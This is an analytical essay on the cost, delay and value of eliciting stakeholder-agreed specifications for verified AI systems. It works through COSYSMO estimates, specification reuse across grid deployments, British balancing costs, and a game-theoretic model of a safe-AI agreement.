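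The benefit seems to grow with the size of the system. *The ROI of systems engineering* (Boehm, Valerdi and Honour, 2008) analysed 161 software projects and adjusted for other influences on cost. Projects that did a minimal job of defining the architecture and resolving risks cost 18 per cent more than thorough ones at ten thousand lines of code, and 92 per cent more at ten million. Both percentages come from one fitted curve, in which the cost ratio is the number of thousands of lines of code raised to the power of about 0.07. The adjustment can't remove every difference between careful and careless organisations, but the result fits the common-sense view that a mistake does more damage when more work depends on it.

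The correlations are most useful for budgeting as a record of what experienced teams found worth spending. They don't establish that a team can halve its overrun by doubling its elicitation budget.

### Do late corrections really cost more?

The usual explanation for the savings is that errors cost more to fix the longer they stay in a project. Changing a sentence in a draft takes a minute, but once engineers have built on it, they may have to change hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests. IfSE (2025), Britain's Institute for Systems Engineering, still states in a guide for professionals that an error costs 21 to 78 times as much to fix during testing as during the requirements stage, and 29 to 1,615 times as much in operation.

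*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced this belief through the literature and found that nearly every citation led to one 1981 book and its author's related work. Much of the original data came from the 1970s, when programmers used punched cards. A NASA paper cited nine sources for the effect, but only one was based on real project data. The others included invented examples and a source missing from the paper's bibliography.

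They then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their time by the minute and recorded the stages at which each of some 47,000 errors was introduced and fixed. The results for requirements errors were as follows.

| Stage at which the error was fixed | Median minutes | Minutes for the slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 or more |
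| Design inspection | 9 | 38 or more |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 or more |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 or more |
| System test | 24 | 126 or more |

The times rise by a factor of two or three towards the end, but they vary so much that the statistical tests could not distinguish any of these stages from the others. No increase in the data comes close to a factor of 21, let alone 1,615.

This is strong evidence against a universal law, but it comes from small projects. The median team had six people and worked for 61 days. All the teams used a disciplined method that catches many errors early, and the data end before the software reached its users. Menzies and colleagues leave open whether the effect holds in very large or high-assurance systems, which certainly include a verified grid controller. Some evidence suggests it does. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixes after delivery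 cost 137 and 117 times as much as early fixes on large projects, though nobody published the underlying numbers. But in a million-line, safety-critical missile defence system, the cost of fixes rose only slowly during implementation and testing.

The study also measured working time with a stopwatch, so it left out waiting, which may be most of the cost of a negotiated specification. Suppose the households notice during the final vote that the specification doesn't require a warning before a power cut. An engineer might add the requirement in an hour, and AI might produce a new proof by the next day. But if the other stakeholders then need two months to consider and approve the change, the delay loses £20 million in benefits from a controller worth £120 million a year. At the first workshop, the same correction would have taken a few minutes of discussion. So it is still worth asking stakeholders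 early, even if late programming changes now take little effort.

### The COSYSMO cost model

A share of total effort is a crude guide, since it says nothing about how complicated the grid is or how well its stakeholders get on. COSYSMO, the Constructive Systems Engineering Cost Model, takes both into account. As Valerdi and Boehm (2010) explain in *COSYSMO*, it estimates systems engineering effort from a system's size and the conditions in which people work:

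effort = A × size^E × M₁ × M₂ × … × M₁₄

A is a constant that converts size into person-months. E is slightly greater than 1, because large systems need disproportionately more coordination. Each M is a multiplier for one condition, equal to 1 when that condition is average. According to SEBoK's *Economic Value of Systems Engineering*, part of an online handbook for systems engineers, size combines four counts:

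- requirements
- interfaces, meaning connections to other systems
- algorithms
- operational scenarios, such as restarting the grid after a blackout

Two of the 14 multipliers concern stakeholders directly. Requirements understanding measures how well the people involved grasp what the system must do. Stakeholder team cohesion covers shared aims, trust, stakeholder diversity and the length of approval cycles.

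Ricardo Valerdi published values for all of these in his 2005 doctoral thesis, using data from large aerospace and defence companies. He set A at 0.25 and E at 1.06, and gave weights for easy, ordinary and difficult items. Suppose a grid controller has 100 requirements (40 easy, 40 ordinary and 20 difficult) and all its other items are ordinary.

| Item | Number | Weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
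| Easy requirements | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Ordinary requirements | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Difficult requirements | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Interfaces | 10 | 2.8 | 28 |
| Algorithms | 5 | 4.1 | 20.5 |
| Operational scenarios | 10 | 14.4 | 144 |
| Total | | | 352.5 |

With every multiplier at 1, the effort is 0.25 × 352.5^1.06, or about 125 person-months of 152 hours each. This covers all the systems engineering, through to integration and testing. Valerdi's thesis attributes 30 per cent of this effort to system design, which includes defining requirements. That share is a reasonable stand-in for the specification phase. It includes some design work that isn't part of a specification, but leaves out the later checking of requirements.

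| Stakeholders | Multiplier | All systems engineering (person-months) | Specification phase (person-months) | Cost of specification phase at £50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive, requirements well understood | 0.65 × 0.60 | 49 | 15 | £110,000 |
| Cohesive | 0.65 | 81 | 24 | £190,000 |
| Average | 1 | 125 | 38 | £290,000 |
| Divided | 1.50 | 188 | 56 | £430,000 |
| Divided, requirements poorly understood | 1.50 × 1.87 | 351 | 105 | £800,000 |

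The effort increases by a factor of 2.3 between very cohesive and very divided stakeholders, and by a factor of 3.1 between the best and worst understanding of the requirements. Careful interviews before drafting starts might therefore save more effort than a skilled mediator would, although division and poor understanding often occur together.

Disagreement can also increase the size. If 20 of the ordinary requirements become difficult because stakeholders dispute them, the size rises to 432.5 and the total for divided stakeholders rises from 188 to 233 person-months.

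Data from the 15 software teams provide a rough check on the estimate. If requirements take 15.7 per cent of a project's effort, a specification phase of 38 person-months implies a project of about 240 person-months, twice the teams' average. A team that expects to build its controller with 50 person-months has probably either overcounted its requirements or underestimated the rest of the work.

The estimate for divided stakeholders is the least reliable. The companies behind the data worked for paying customers, and their stakeholders were mostly professionals who wanted the system built. A multiplier of 1.5 can represent slow approvals and unclear priorities, but the formula always assumes that the project gets finished, so it ignores the chance that opponents stop it, as parents did in Boston. The figures also leave out stakeholders' unpaid hours, any lawsuit and payments to a citizens'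 panel. On the other hand, the data predate capable language models, which would now reduce the effort by doing much of the drafting and interviewing.

A newer version, COSYSMO 3.0, has an exponent with three adjustable components, along with 15 multipliers and a submodel for reuse (USC Center for Systems and Software Engineering, 2017). Conditions that raise the exponent increase the estimated effort most for the largest systems.

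The exponent also gives a first answer to a question Dalrymple's 2024 thesis left open, whether many small specifications take more effort than one large one. With an exponent of 1.06, splitting a specification into 100 equal and independent parts reduces the total effort by about 24 per cent. Teams would quickly lose this modest saving if they had to define harm from scratch for each part.

### What a second deployment can reuse

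A developer with one working grid controller will want to sell it to a second grid, and much of the first specification will still apply. Valerdi, Gaffney and colleagues, in *Extensions of COSYSMO to Represent Reuse*, adapt the model to this situation by converting old requirements into an equivalent number of new ones:

equivalent size = new + c_M × modified + c_R × reused + c_D × deleted

Each *c* is the effort for one such requirement, relative to a new one. A reused requirement is expected to take no more effort than a new one. A modified or deleted requirement can take more if people have already done work that depends on it.

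The paper gives no values for *c*, but Gan Wang, Valerdi and Jared Fortune later published a set for systems engineering. A modified requirement counts as 0.65 of a new one and a deleted one as 0.51. A requirement that engineers adopt unchanged but still have to integrate and test counts as 0.43, and one that needs only routine management counts as 0.15. Fortune also estimated that a requirement written for reuse takes 1.38 times as much effort as an ordinary one, because its writers have to think about systems other than their own.

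The next step is to decide which requirements belong in which category.

| Part of the specification | At a second grid |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm, such as what counts as a blackout | Adopt, after checking that they fit the new world model |
| Templates, such as "every hospital that loses power gets it back within *t* minutes" | Keep the form and choose a new *t* |
| Test cases and lists of criteria people forgot last time | Adopt and extend |
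| Risk limits | Set locally, since they depend on what the grid can achieve and what people accept |
| Weights and disagreement points | Set locally, since they depend on who the stakeholders are and how they fare now |
| Consent | Obtain locally, unless a body with authority over both grids can give it |

Even a definition that transfers well to later deployments needs checking in each one. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost less than a minute into its flight in 1996 because it reused guidance software from the slower Ariane 4, and a number that had always fit in its allotted memory on the old rocket became too large. The requirement to keep that part of the software running after lift-off also came from Ariane 4, and served no purpose on the new rocket. A definition of "blackout" written for a city grid could fail in a similar way on an island, where the lights may stay on while the frequency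 becomes unstable enough to damage equipment.

Developers also tend to be too hopeful about reuse. The National Research Council lists inherited hardware and software that didn't deliver the expected savings among the causes of cost growth in space missions. It also summarizes earlier advice that NASA "carefully evaluate design heritage credits", meaning claims that a new mission will be cheap because it resembles an old one.

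American organ allocation is another reason for caution about templates. The kidney committee could copy the framework of the lung score, but it still had to choose its own factors and weights and had not finished after about four years.

### The second deployment and the tenth

Suppose that, measured by size, a second grid can adopt 40 per cent of the specification unchanged and modify another 30 per cent, while the remaining 30 per cent is new. Its equivalent size is then

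0.40 × 0.43 + 0.30 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.67

of the original. With average stakeholders, the specification phase falls from 38 to about 25 person-months. (The exponent would reduce this slightly further, by less than one person-month.)

By the tenth grid, the shared 40 per cent may be so familiar that it needs only routine management, which would lower its weight from 0.43 to 0.15. The equivalent size would then be 0.56, which corresponds to about 21 person-months. Further experience can't lower the total much while 30 per cent of each specification is new, because the new and modified parts alone account for about 19 person-months.

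In an independent comparison, tiered environmental reviews took 55 per cent as long as standard ones. This is close to the estimate for the tenth grid, although the review figure measures time rather than effort. A saving of a third to nearly a half therefore seems reasonable for later deployments, as long as the sites are similar.

The average effort per site over *n* deployments is F/*n* + *m*, where F is the shared effort that the developer spends once and *m* is the effort at each site. Writing 70 per cent of the first specification for reuse raises the first site's effort from 38 to about 48 person-months. If each site needs 25 of those, F is about 23. The developer recovers the extra effort at the second site, where the average falls to about 36 person-months, below the 38 for a specification not written for reuse. Over ten sites the average is about 27.

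These figures leave out the cost of obtaining consent, and Bachmann and colleagues think each use of an AI system needs separate consent. At the OECD's average prices, a citizens' jury costs roughly £60,000 and a full citizens' assembly roughly £1.6 million. If each site holds its own jury or assembly, the cost becomes part of *m*.

| Average cost per deployment | One site | Two sites | Ten sites | Saving from one site to ten |
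|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification work only | £360,000 | £280,000 | £210,000 | 42% |
| With a citizens' jury at each site | £420,000 | £340,000 | £270,000 | 37% |
| With a citizens' assembly at each site | £1.96 million | £1.88 million | £1.81 million | 8% |

If every site holds its own assembly, reusing the text hardly reduces the total cost. The developer would save far more by finding a form of consent that covers several sites. In aviation, for example, national regulators and an international body could approve the ACAS X standard without asking each airport. Britain's electricity codes apply across the whole transmission system, so one approved change can cover every controller that works within it. It might be sensible for a national assembly to settle the definitions of harm and the outer limits on risk once, and for a small jury at each site to choose weights within those limits.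 If ten sites shared one £1.6 million assembly and each held its own jury, the average cost per site would be about £430,000.

### When requirements keep changing

The estimates so far assume that the list of requirements does not change after it is written. Capers Jones, who collected data on thousands of software projects, estimated that requirements typically grow by around 2 per cent a month during development. If nine months pass between the first full draft and final approval, 100 requirements become about 120. For average stakeholders, this raises the effort for the first specification phase from 38 person-months to about 45. Slow approval therefore increases the direct cost as well as the delay.

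There should be less of this growth in the parts a second grid inherits, because the first grid's stakeholders have already found many of the omissions. But shared definitions also create new work. When one grid's stakeholders have a good reason to change the definition of a hospital, every other grid must either adopt the change or maintain its own version. If a tenth of the shared requirements change each year and each change takes 0.65 times as much effort as a new requirement, keeping up takes each site about one person-month a year.

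That is manageable if engineers only have to run the proof again. If each change also needs a new vote at every site, a problem at one of ten grids will lead to ten votes. Agreeing in advance on which updates need no vote would avoid most of these votes. For example, a definition of "hospital" that protects more buildings could take effect without a vote as long as all the other limits still hold, while a narrower one would go back to the people it leaves out.

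## When cost and delay outweigh the value of a deployment

Whether a long specification phase is worthwhile depends on the deployment's value. Let V be the annual benefit of a working controller, C the direct cost of reaching agreement, and *d* the delay this adds, in years.

The controller's useful life may end on a fixed date, for example because new power lines will remove the problem it solves. In that case, the benefits of the first *d* years are never recovered, and the total loss is C + *d*V. If the controller will instead run for ten years whenever it starts, the delay only postpones the benefits, and the loss is C plus lost interest. At 5 per cent interest, receiving ten years of benefits 18 months late reduces their present value by about 7 per cent, or roughly 0.56 × V.

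The table applies both formulas to three invented deployments, each with C = £3 million and *d* = 1.5 years. The £3 million is deliberately cautious. Specification work with divided stakeholders who understand the requirements poorly, plus a full citizens' assembly, costs about £2.4 million, which leaves about £0.6 million for stakeholders' own hours and lawyers.

| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
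| Benefit per year | £200m | £5m | £0.2m |
| Benefit over ten years | £2,000m | £50m | £2m |
| Direct cost | £3m | £3m | £3m |
| Cost of delay, fixed end date | £300m | £7.5m | £0.3m |
| Total loss, fixed end date | £303m | £10.5m | £3.3m |
| Total loss as a share of ten-year benefit | 15% | 21% | 165% |
| Cost of delay, benefits postponed | £112m | £2.8m | £0.1m |
| Total loss, benefits postponed | £115m | £5.8m | £3.1m |

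For the large deployment, nearly all of the loss comes from delay. A month is worth £16.7 million, so the developer could double its spending on elicitation and still gain if that brought the launch forward six days. For the small deployment, over nine tenths of the loss is direct cost, and removing the delay entirely would still leave it £1 million short over ten years. The two kinds of loss are equal at a benefit of £2 million a year if the end date is fixed, or about £5.4 million a year if the benefits are only postponed.

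For small deployments, therefore, reducing the cost of a specification matters more than producing it faster. With a ten-year window and an 18-month delay, a £3 million agreement pays for itself only if the controller brings in more than about £350,000 a year, before engineering costs. If the direct cost falls to £270,000, the estimated average for ten similar sites that each hold a citizens' jury, that minimum falls to about £32,000 a year. The small deployment in the table would then gain £1.4 million over ten years instead of losing £1.3 million. Reusing a specification therefore determines whether a small deployment goes ahead, but it matters to a large one mainly if it saves time.

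### What the delay buys

These sums leave out the benefit of stakeholder agreement, which is meant to prevent failures like Boston's, where a timetable that nobody had shown to families delivered nothing. Suppose the large controller would survive public opposition with probability *p* if the developer launched it at once, and *q* if stakeholders agreed on the specification first. Launching at once is worth *p* × £2,000 million on average, and waiting is worth *q* × £1,700 million − £3 million.

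If *p* is 60 per cent, waiting is worthwhile as long as *q* is above 71 per cent. If the delay were six months instead of 18, *q* would only need to be above 63 per cent. But if the controller already has more than about an 85 per cent chance of surviving, no consultation can make up for 18 months of lost benefits. The calculation assumes that a rejected controller earns nothing and does no damage. It also leaves out the harm a careless specification would do to people, which may justify the wait even when the financial return doesn't.

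### What a British grid controller could save

The large case has some basis in ARIA's plans. Like Dalrymple, Ammann looks for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and her 2026 thesis specifies that this means "in mature deployment". A new controller would probably start with part of the grid and earn less at first. This slow start doesn't reduce the cost of delay if the end date is fixed, because a controller that starts 18 months late still goes through those early stages and loses 18 months at full scale.

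The National Energy System Operator (NESO) runs the electricity grid in Great Britain. It has to match supply to demand every second and keep the flow on each line within safe limits, and it pays generators and other companies to help. NESO put these *balancing costs* at £2.99 billion in 2025, up from £2.5 billion the year before. In July 2026 they were £298 million, £56 million more than NESO had forecast in mid-June (NESO, 2026). To save £200 million a year, a controller would have to cut the 2025 bill by just under 7 per cent.

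That is a plausible target, but software can remove only some of the cost. About 60 per cent of it came from *constraints*. When a line is full, NESO pays generators on one side of it to produce less and others, usually gas plants, to produce more. Software can't build bigger lines, although it might make better use of the existing ones or choose a better week for maintenance. pv magazine's *Grid balancing costs up 10% in Great Britain* reports that the volume of constrained electricity rose by 81 per cent in the 2024–25 financial year, when planned outages in Scotland coincided with strong winds. ARIA dropped its call for applications that control physical systems, so its programme hasn't tested how much a verified controller could save.

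Households may also save less than the reduction in balancing costs. NESO's *Balancing costs* explains that cutting these costs may require investment elsewhere in the electricity system, and that some of them replace costs consumers would otherwise pay through other charges. V in the formula should be the saving after these effects, which could be well below the headline figure.

### Whether the savings will wait

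The choice between the two formulas depends on future constraint costs, and the forecasts differ widely. *Grid lock* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) reports that NESO expects these costs to rise from £2.0 billion in 2025/26 to £3.9 billion in 2027. *Reformed National Pricing Measures on GB Grid Constraint Costs* (LCP Delta, 2026) cites an earlier NESO worst case of £7.4 billion by 2030. But EDF, an energy company with a stake in how the market changes, points out that NESO had forecast £2.6 billion to £4.2 billion for 2025 and the actual figure was £1.8 billion.

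The latest data fit the higher forecasts better. Young (2026), in *Cost of switching off wind farms passes £1.5bn, topping 2025 total*, reports that constraints on wind farms had cost £1.51 billion by early October 2026, including a record £404 million in September. The figures come from the supplier Octopus Energy.

New transmission lines should reduce constraint costs in the longer run. The UK government's *Reformed National Pricing (RNP) Delivery Plan* describes up to £70 billion of investment in the transmission network over five years, which the government expects to help. LCP Delta estimates that a combination of market reforms could cut constraint costs by up to 60 per cent in 2030. Both changes would leave less for a controller to save.

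A controller that saves 5 per cent of constraint costs would be worth £195 million in a year like NESO's forecast for 2027, but £100 million in a year like 2025/26. If costs peak in the late 2020s and then fall, a team that arrives 18 months late misses the most valuable months, so *d*V calculated from an average year understates the loss. It overstates the loss if costs keep rising until 2030, because the team then misses the least valuable months.

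The new lines may be late too. One undersea cable, Eastern Green Link 1, was due in 2027, but by April 2025 its owners expected to finish it in April 2029, 16 months after it was needed. The National Audit Office's *Upgrading the electricity transmission network* warned in September 2026 that such delays will raise constraint costs. The delays would also extend the period in which a controller is most useful, which might make up for some of the benefits lost to a slow negotiation.

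### Counting only what verified AI adds

Much of this delay would happen even without verified AI. NESO already holds regular workshops on balancing costs and an open technical forum every Wednesday. It also consults on new services, such as one for Scotland that disconnects generators automatically after a fault, so that the lines can safely carry more power the rest of the time. NESO's *Constraints project quarterly webinar* (2026) shows that the consultation on this service was complete by June 2026, but the service is not due to start until the last quarter of 2027, more than a year later.

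The overhead of a verified controller should be measured against an ordinary one that goes through the usual procedures. Suppose the ordinary controller would need 12 months and £2 million for consultation and approval, and the verified one needs 18 months and £3 million. Verification then adds £1 million plus half a year of lost benefits. For the large deployment, this comes to £101 million, a third of the loss in the table. The extra time and money go to work that an ordinary consultation can skip, such as agreeing on numerical limits and disagreement points, and checking that the formulas match what people wanted.

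The comparison changes if a rival can avoid the procedures. Suppose a company offers an unverified controller that would save the same £200 million a year and could start immediately, but would cause accidents costing an average of *h* million pounds a year. Over ten years, the unverified controller is worth 10 × (200 − *h*) million pounds, while the verified one, starting 18 months later, is worth £1,697 million if it causes no accidents. The public does better to wait if *h* is above about 30, which is the average annual loss from a 1 per cent chance each year of a £3 billion blackout.

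If the operator can install the rival now and replace it when the verified controller is ready, the benefits of verification have to cover only its £3 million direct cost over the remaining eight and a half years. Expected accident losses of about £350,000 a year are enough for that. However, running the rival in the meantime exposes people to the unverified system for 18 months, and the operator may never replace a system that works.

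But the developer of the verified controller loses the whole value of the deployment if the rival signs a ten-year contract first, however much safer the developer's product is. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by requiring every supplier to prove that its controller meets the same specification, but then nobody could start until stakeholders had agreed on that specification.

### The strategic model in the 2024 thesis

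In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple used game theory to model competition between countries or AI companies. In the model, two parties each choose either to use highly capable AI only inside systems with safety guarantees or to race ahead with mainstream AI. He scored the outcomes from 0, an accident that destroys everything of value, to 1, winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident.

Using only safe systems costs money. For T years, until the world is well enough defended to release unrestricted AI, the safe systems produce only a fraction *a*₀ of the value that unrestricted AI would have produced. After that, they produce all of it. The share of the total value retained is

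A = *a*₀(1 − *g*^T) + *g*^T

where *g* is what a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit today. Dalrymple set *g* to 1/1.0533, T to 10 years and *a*₀ to 16.9 per cent. About 59 per cent of all discounted future value then falls after the tenth year. The safe approach keeps all of that and 16.9 per cent of the other 41, which makes A about 66 per cent.

His other assumptions were:

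- Mainstream AI causes an accident with a probability of 50 per cent, and safe design with a probability of 0.6 per cent.
- A party that stays safe while the other races wins only 5 per cent of the time.
- The loser keeps 10 per cent of the value if mainstream AI wins without an accident, and at least 99 per cent of the winner's share if safe design wins.

This gives each party the following payoffs.

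| | The other stays safe | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Stay safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Race | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A party that breaks the agreement while the other keeps it gets a payoff of 0.51. It wins 95 per cent of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, which leaves 0.475. In the remaining 5 per cent the safe party wins and shares the result, which adds about 0.03. If both keep the agreement, each gets 0.66, so neither gains by deserting alone and the agreement is a *Nash equilibrium*. Racing is also an equilibrium, because a party that expects the other to race gets 0.28 by racing and 0.08 by staying safe. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on whether the parties trust each other.

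### How much overhead the agreement can bear

Elicitation can weaken the agreement by lowering *a*₀ or lengthening T. With Dalrymple's other numbers, staying safe together is worth about 0.989A and deserting is worth about 0.475 + 0.049A. The two are equal when A is 50.5 per cent. If *a*₀ stays at 16.9 per cent, A falls to that level when T reaches 17.4 years, so elicitation could add more than seven years of delay before deserting became the better choice.

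The agreement becomes fragile well before that. The last column of the table shows how sure each party must be that the other will stay for staying to be its better choice.

| Case | *a*₀ | T (years) | Value retained | Stay together | Desert | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple's numbers | 16.9% | 10 | 66% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 57% |
| 18 months longer | 16.9% | 11.5 | 63% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 63% |
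| Half the interim value | 8.45% | 10 | 63% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 63% |
| Five years longer | 16.9% | 15 | 55% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 83% |
| The limit | 16.9% | 17.4 | 51% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |

Delaying the whole transition by 18 months does about as much harm as losing half of the interim value. Time is the more dangerous overhead here, as in a single large deployment, because most of the value comes after the wait. Halving *a*₀ also lowers the limit on T from 17.4 years to 15.0.

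Dalrymple summed up his requirements as a transition that takes less than 15 years and provides more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value along the way. The model's requirements are slightly stricter when both figures are near these limits. With an *a*₀ of 5 per cent, desertion becomes worthwhile after about 14 years, and a 15-year transition needs an *a*₀ of at least 8.6 per cent.

The parties' beliefs matter more than the true numbers, because they have to decide in advance. In the thesis's main chart, Dalrymple put opinion at the time at 30 years and 3 per cent, where even mutual racing looks better than mutual restraint. He hoped that a successful programme would shift opinion to about 13 years and 6 per cent, even if the truth was closer to 10 years and 20 per cent. At 6 per cent the limit is 14.4 years, so parties with those beliefs would have only about 17 months to spare. An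 unexpected 18 months of negotiation would be enough to break the agreement.

### What the result depends on

The answer depends largely on the discount rate. Dalrymple took 5.33 per cent from the interest rate on overnight loans between American banks at the time and applied it to the whole future. At 1 per cent, a rate he used elsewhere in the thesis for the distant future, desertion would not become worthwhile until T reached about 91 years, and a few years of elicitation would hardly matter. At 10 per cent the limit is 9.5 years, so the agreement would fail even without any overhead. A government that plans for future generations and a company whose investors want their money back within five years could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same model.

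The 50 per cent accident risk for mainstream AI matters as much. Dalrymple chose it as the least confident estimate for someone who doesn't know which of two outcomes will happen, and gave a mathematical argument for that choice. He did not derive it from evidence about AI. With his other numbers, staying in the agreement is worthwhile only for a party that puts the risk above 34 per cent, or above 46 per cent if the transition takes 15 years. A party that believes the risk is 10 per cent would leave any agreement that lasted more than about two years and two months, so an 18-month negotiation is a very long delay for that party.

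The model also has only two parties, who choose once. With more parties, trust is harder to achieve. If one deserter would ruin the agreement and each of five others independently has a 90 per cent chance of staying, the chance that all five stay is 59 per cent, barely above the 57 per cent that Dalrymple's numbers require. If the parties could choose again each year, the shorter remaining wait would make staying more attractive, but mainstream AI would keep improving, so a deserter might win sooner or with less risk.

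In the model, the interim value also stays constant until year T and then jumps to 100 per cent. In reality, it would probably grow as teams finished more specifications and reused them. Slow elicitation would hold back that growth, most of all in the early years, when every domain needs its first specification.

### Whether separate negotiations lengthen the transition

T is the time it takes to make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI, and most elicitation has little effect on it. If the stakeholders of one power grid argue for an extra 18 months about which district loses power first, that grid's savings arrive late, but researchers elsewhere can keep building defences.

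Suppose every deployment would have been ready on the first day, but parallel negotiations delay them all by 18 months. The interim value from those months is lost, but T stays at 10 years. A falls from 66 per cent to 65, which barely affects the agreement. In this model, a hundred such negotiations do far less damage than one 18-month delay at the end of the transition.

Some negotiations can still lengthen T. davidad's 2022 plan needed a single worldwide bargain before the system that would end the period of acute risk could run, so each month of bargaining would have added a month to T. The same applies to any defence that needs broad agreement first, such as a system with authority to disconnect parts of the internet during an attack. A verified firewall is much less likely to cause such a delay because its buyers largely agree.

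Separate negotiations can also delay each other if they need the same people. If a regulator can handle ten specifications at a time and each takes 18 months, a hundred take 15 years. Even then, T grows only if the later ones include something the transition needs, so a regulator could protect the timetable by handling defensive systems first.

Elicitation may be worth the time even when it lengthens the transition. Dalrymple's figure of 0.6 per cent for the accident risk of safe design depends on good specifications. In his model, adding 18 months to the transition is as bad as raising that risk from 0.6 per cent to about 6 per cent. If hurried specifications would add more than five or six percentage points of accident risk, both parties are better off with the slower process, as long as they trust each other to wait.

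If the international consensus that Ammann now doubts never comes, the relevant column of the payoff table is the one in which the other party races. In this model, staying safe alone would be unattractive however short elicitation became, because the 0.08 comes mostly from losing the race. Overhead would then matter mainly to individual deployments.

### Fast AI progress and the price of waiting

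Rapid progress in AI makes the same negotiation more expensive by shortening the other work needed for deployment. An 18-month negotiation causes little delay if most of it can run alongside two years of engineering. If AI cuts the engineering to three months, the same negotiation delays the controller by 15 months, which costs £250 million for the large deployment. AI can also speed up the interviews and drafting, but it can do little to shorten the wait for decisions from groups such as a residents' association that meets once a month.

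Progress may also shorten the useful life of each controller. If a better one replaces it after two years, the large deployment earns £400 million in that time and loses £303 million of it to elicitation and delay. The medium deployment earns £10 million but loses £10.5 million, so it is no longer worth doing.

The cost and delay of negotiating a specification are easier to justify if the specification outlives the controller. A limit on blackouts, for example, applies to any controller, whatever AI produced it, and a new controller can use the same specification once there is a proof that it stays within the limit. As AI makes proofs easier to find, replacing the controller might take days and need no new negotiation. The developer can then spread the cost and delay over the life of the specification, which could be ten years even if no controller lasts more than one.

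A specification can still go out of date before stakeholders approve it. The nearest evidence is the funding competition that ARIA stopped because of AI progress, but the competition was meant to build AI capabilities, so better AI was bound to affect it. A rule that hospitals must get their power back within ten minutes depends much less on the current state of AI.

The limits in a specification do fairly little harm when they become outdated. Suppose stakeholders agree to at most two hours of blackouts a year because no controller can do better, and a year later a new controller can keep them to one hour. The new controller satisfies the old limit, so the proof remains useful, but the stakeholders miss an improvement until they tighten the limit.

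World models can fail more abruptly. In the ARIA interview, davidad said that general-purpose AI lets more people carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. A world model that assumes attackers can disable only one substation at a time may be reasonable when work on it begins but wrong by the time of the vote. The proof would still be valid under that assumption, but it would not cover attackers who can disable several substations at once.

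Long negotiations are especially likely to have to start again. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance each month that something forces a restart, and that the stakeholders find out only at the end. A six-month process succeeds at the first attempt 83 per cent of the time and takes about seven months on average, including repeats. An 18-month process succeeds at the first attempt 58 per cent of the time and takes 31 months on average, so tripling the length of the process more than quadruples the expected wait.

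Starting again from nothing is the worst way to deal with a change, and in her thesis Ammann calls for tools that would avoid it. They would let people and AI update models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more, and would include monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model while the system runs. With such tools, a team could launch under cautious limits after six months and relax them later, keeping the old controller ready as a backup. Launching the large deployment a year earlier would bring in up to £200 million, less the value lost to reduced performance under the cautious limits. The stakeholders would have to settle the most serious harms before the launch, but could leave the finer trade-offs until they had seen the controller at work.
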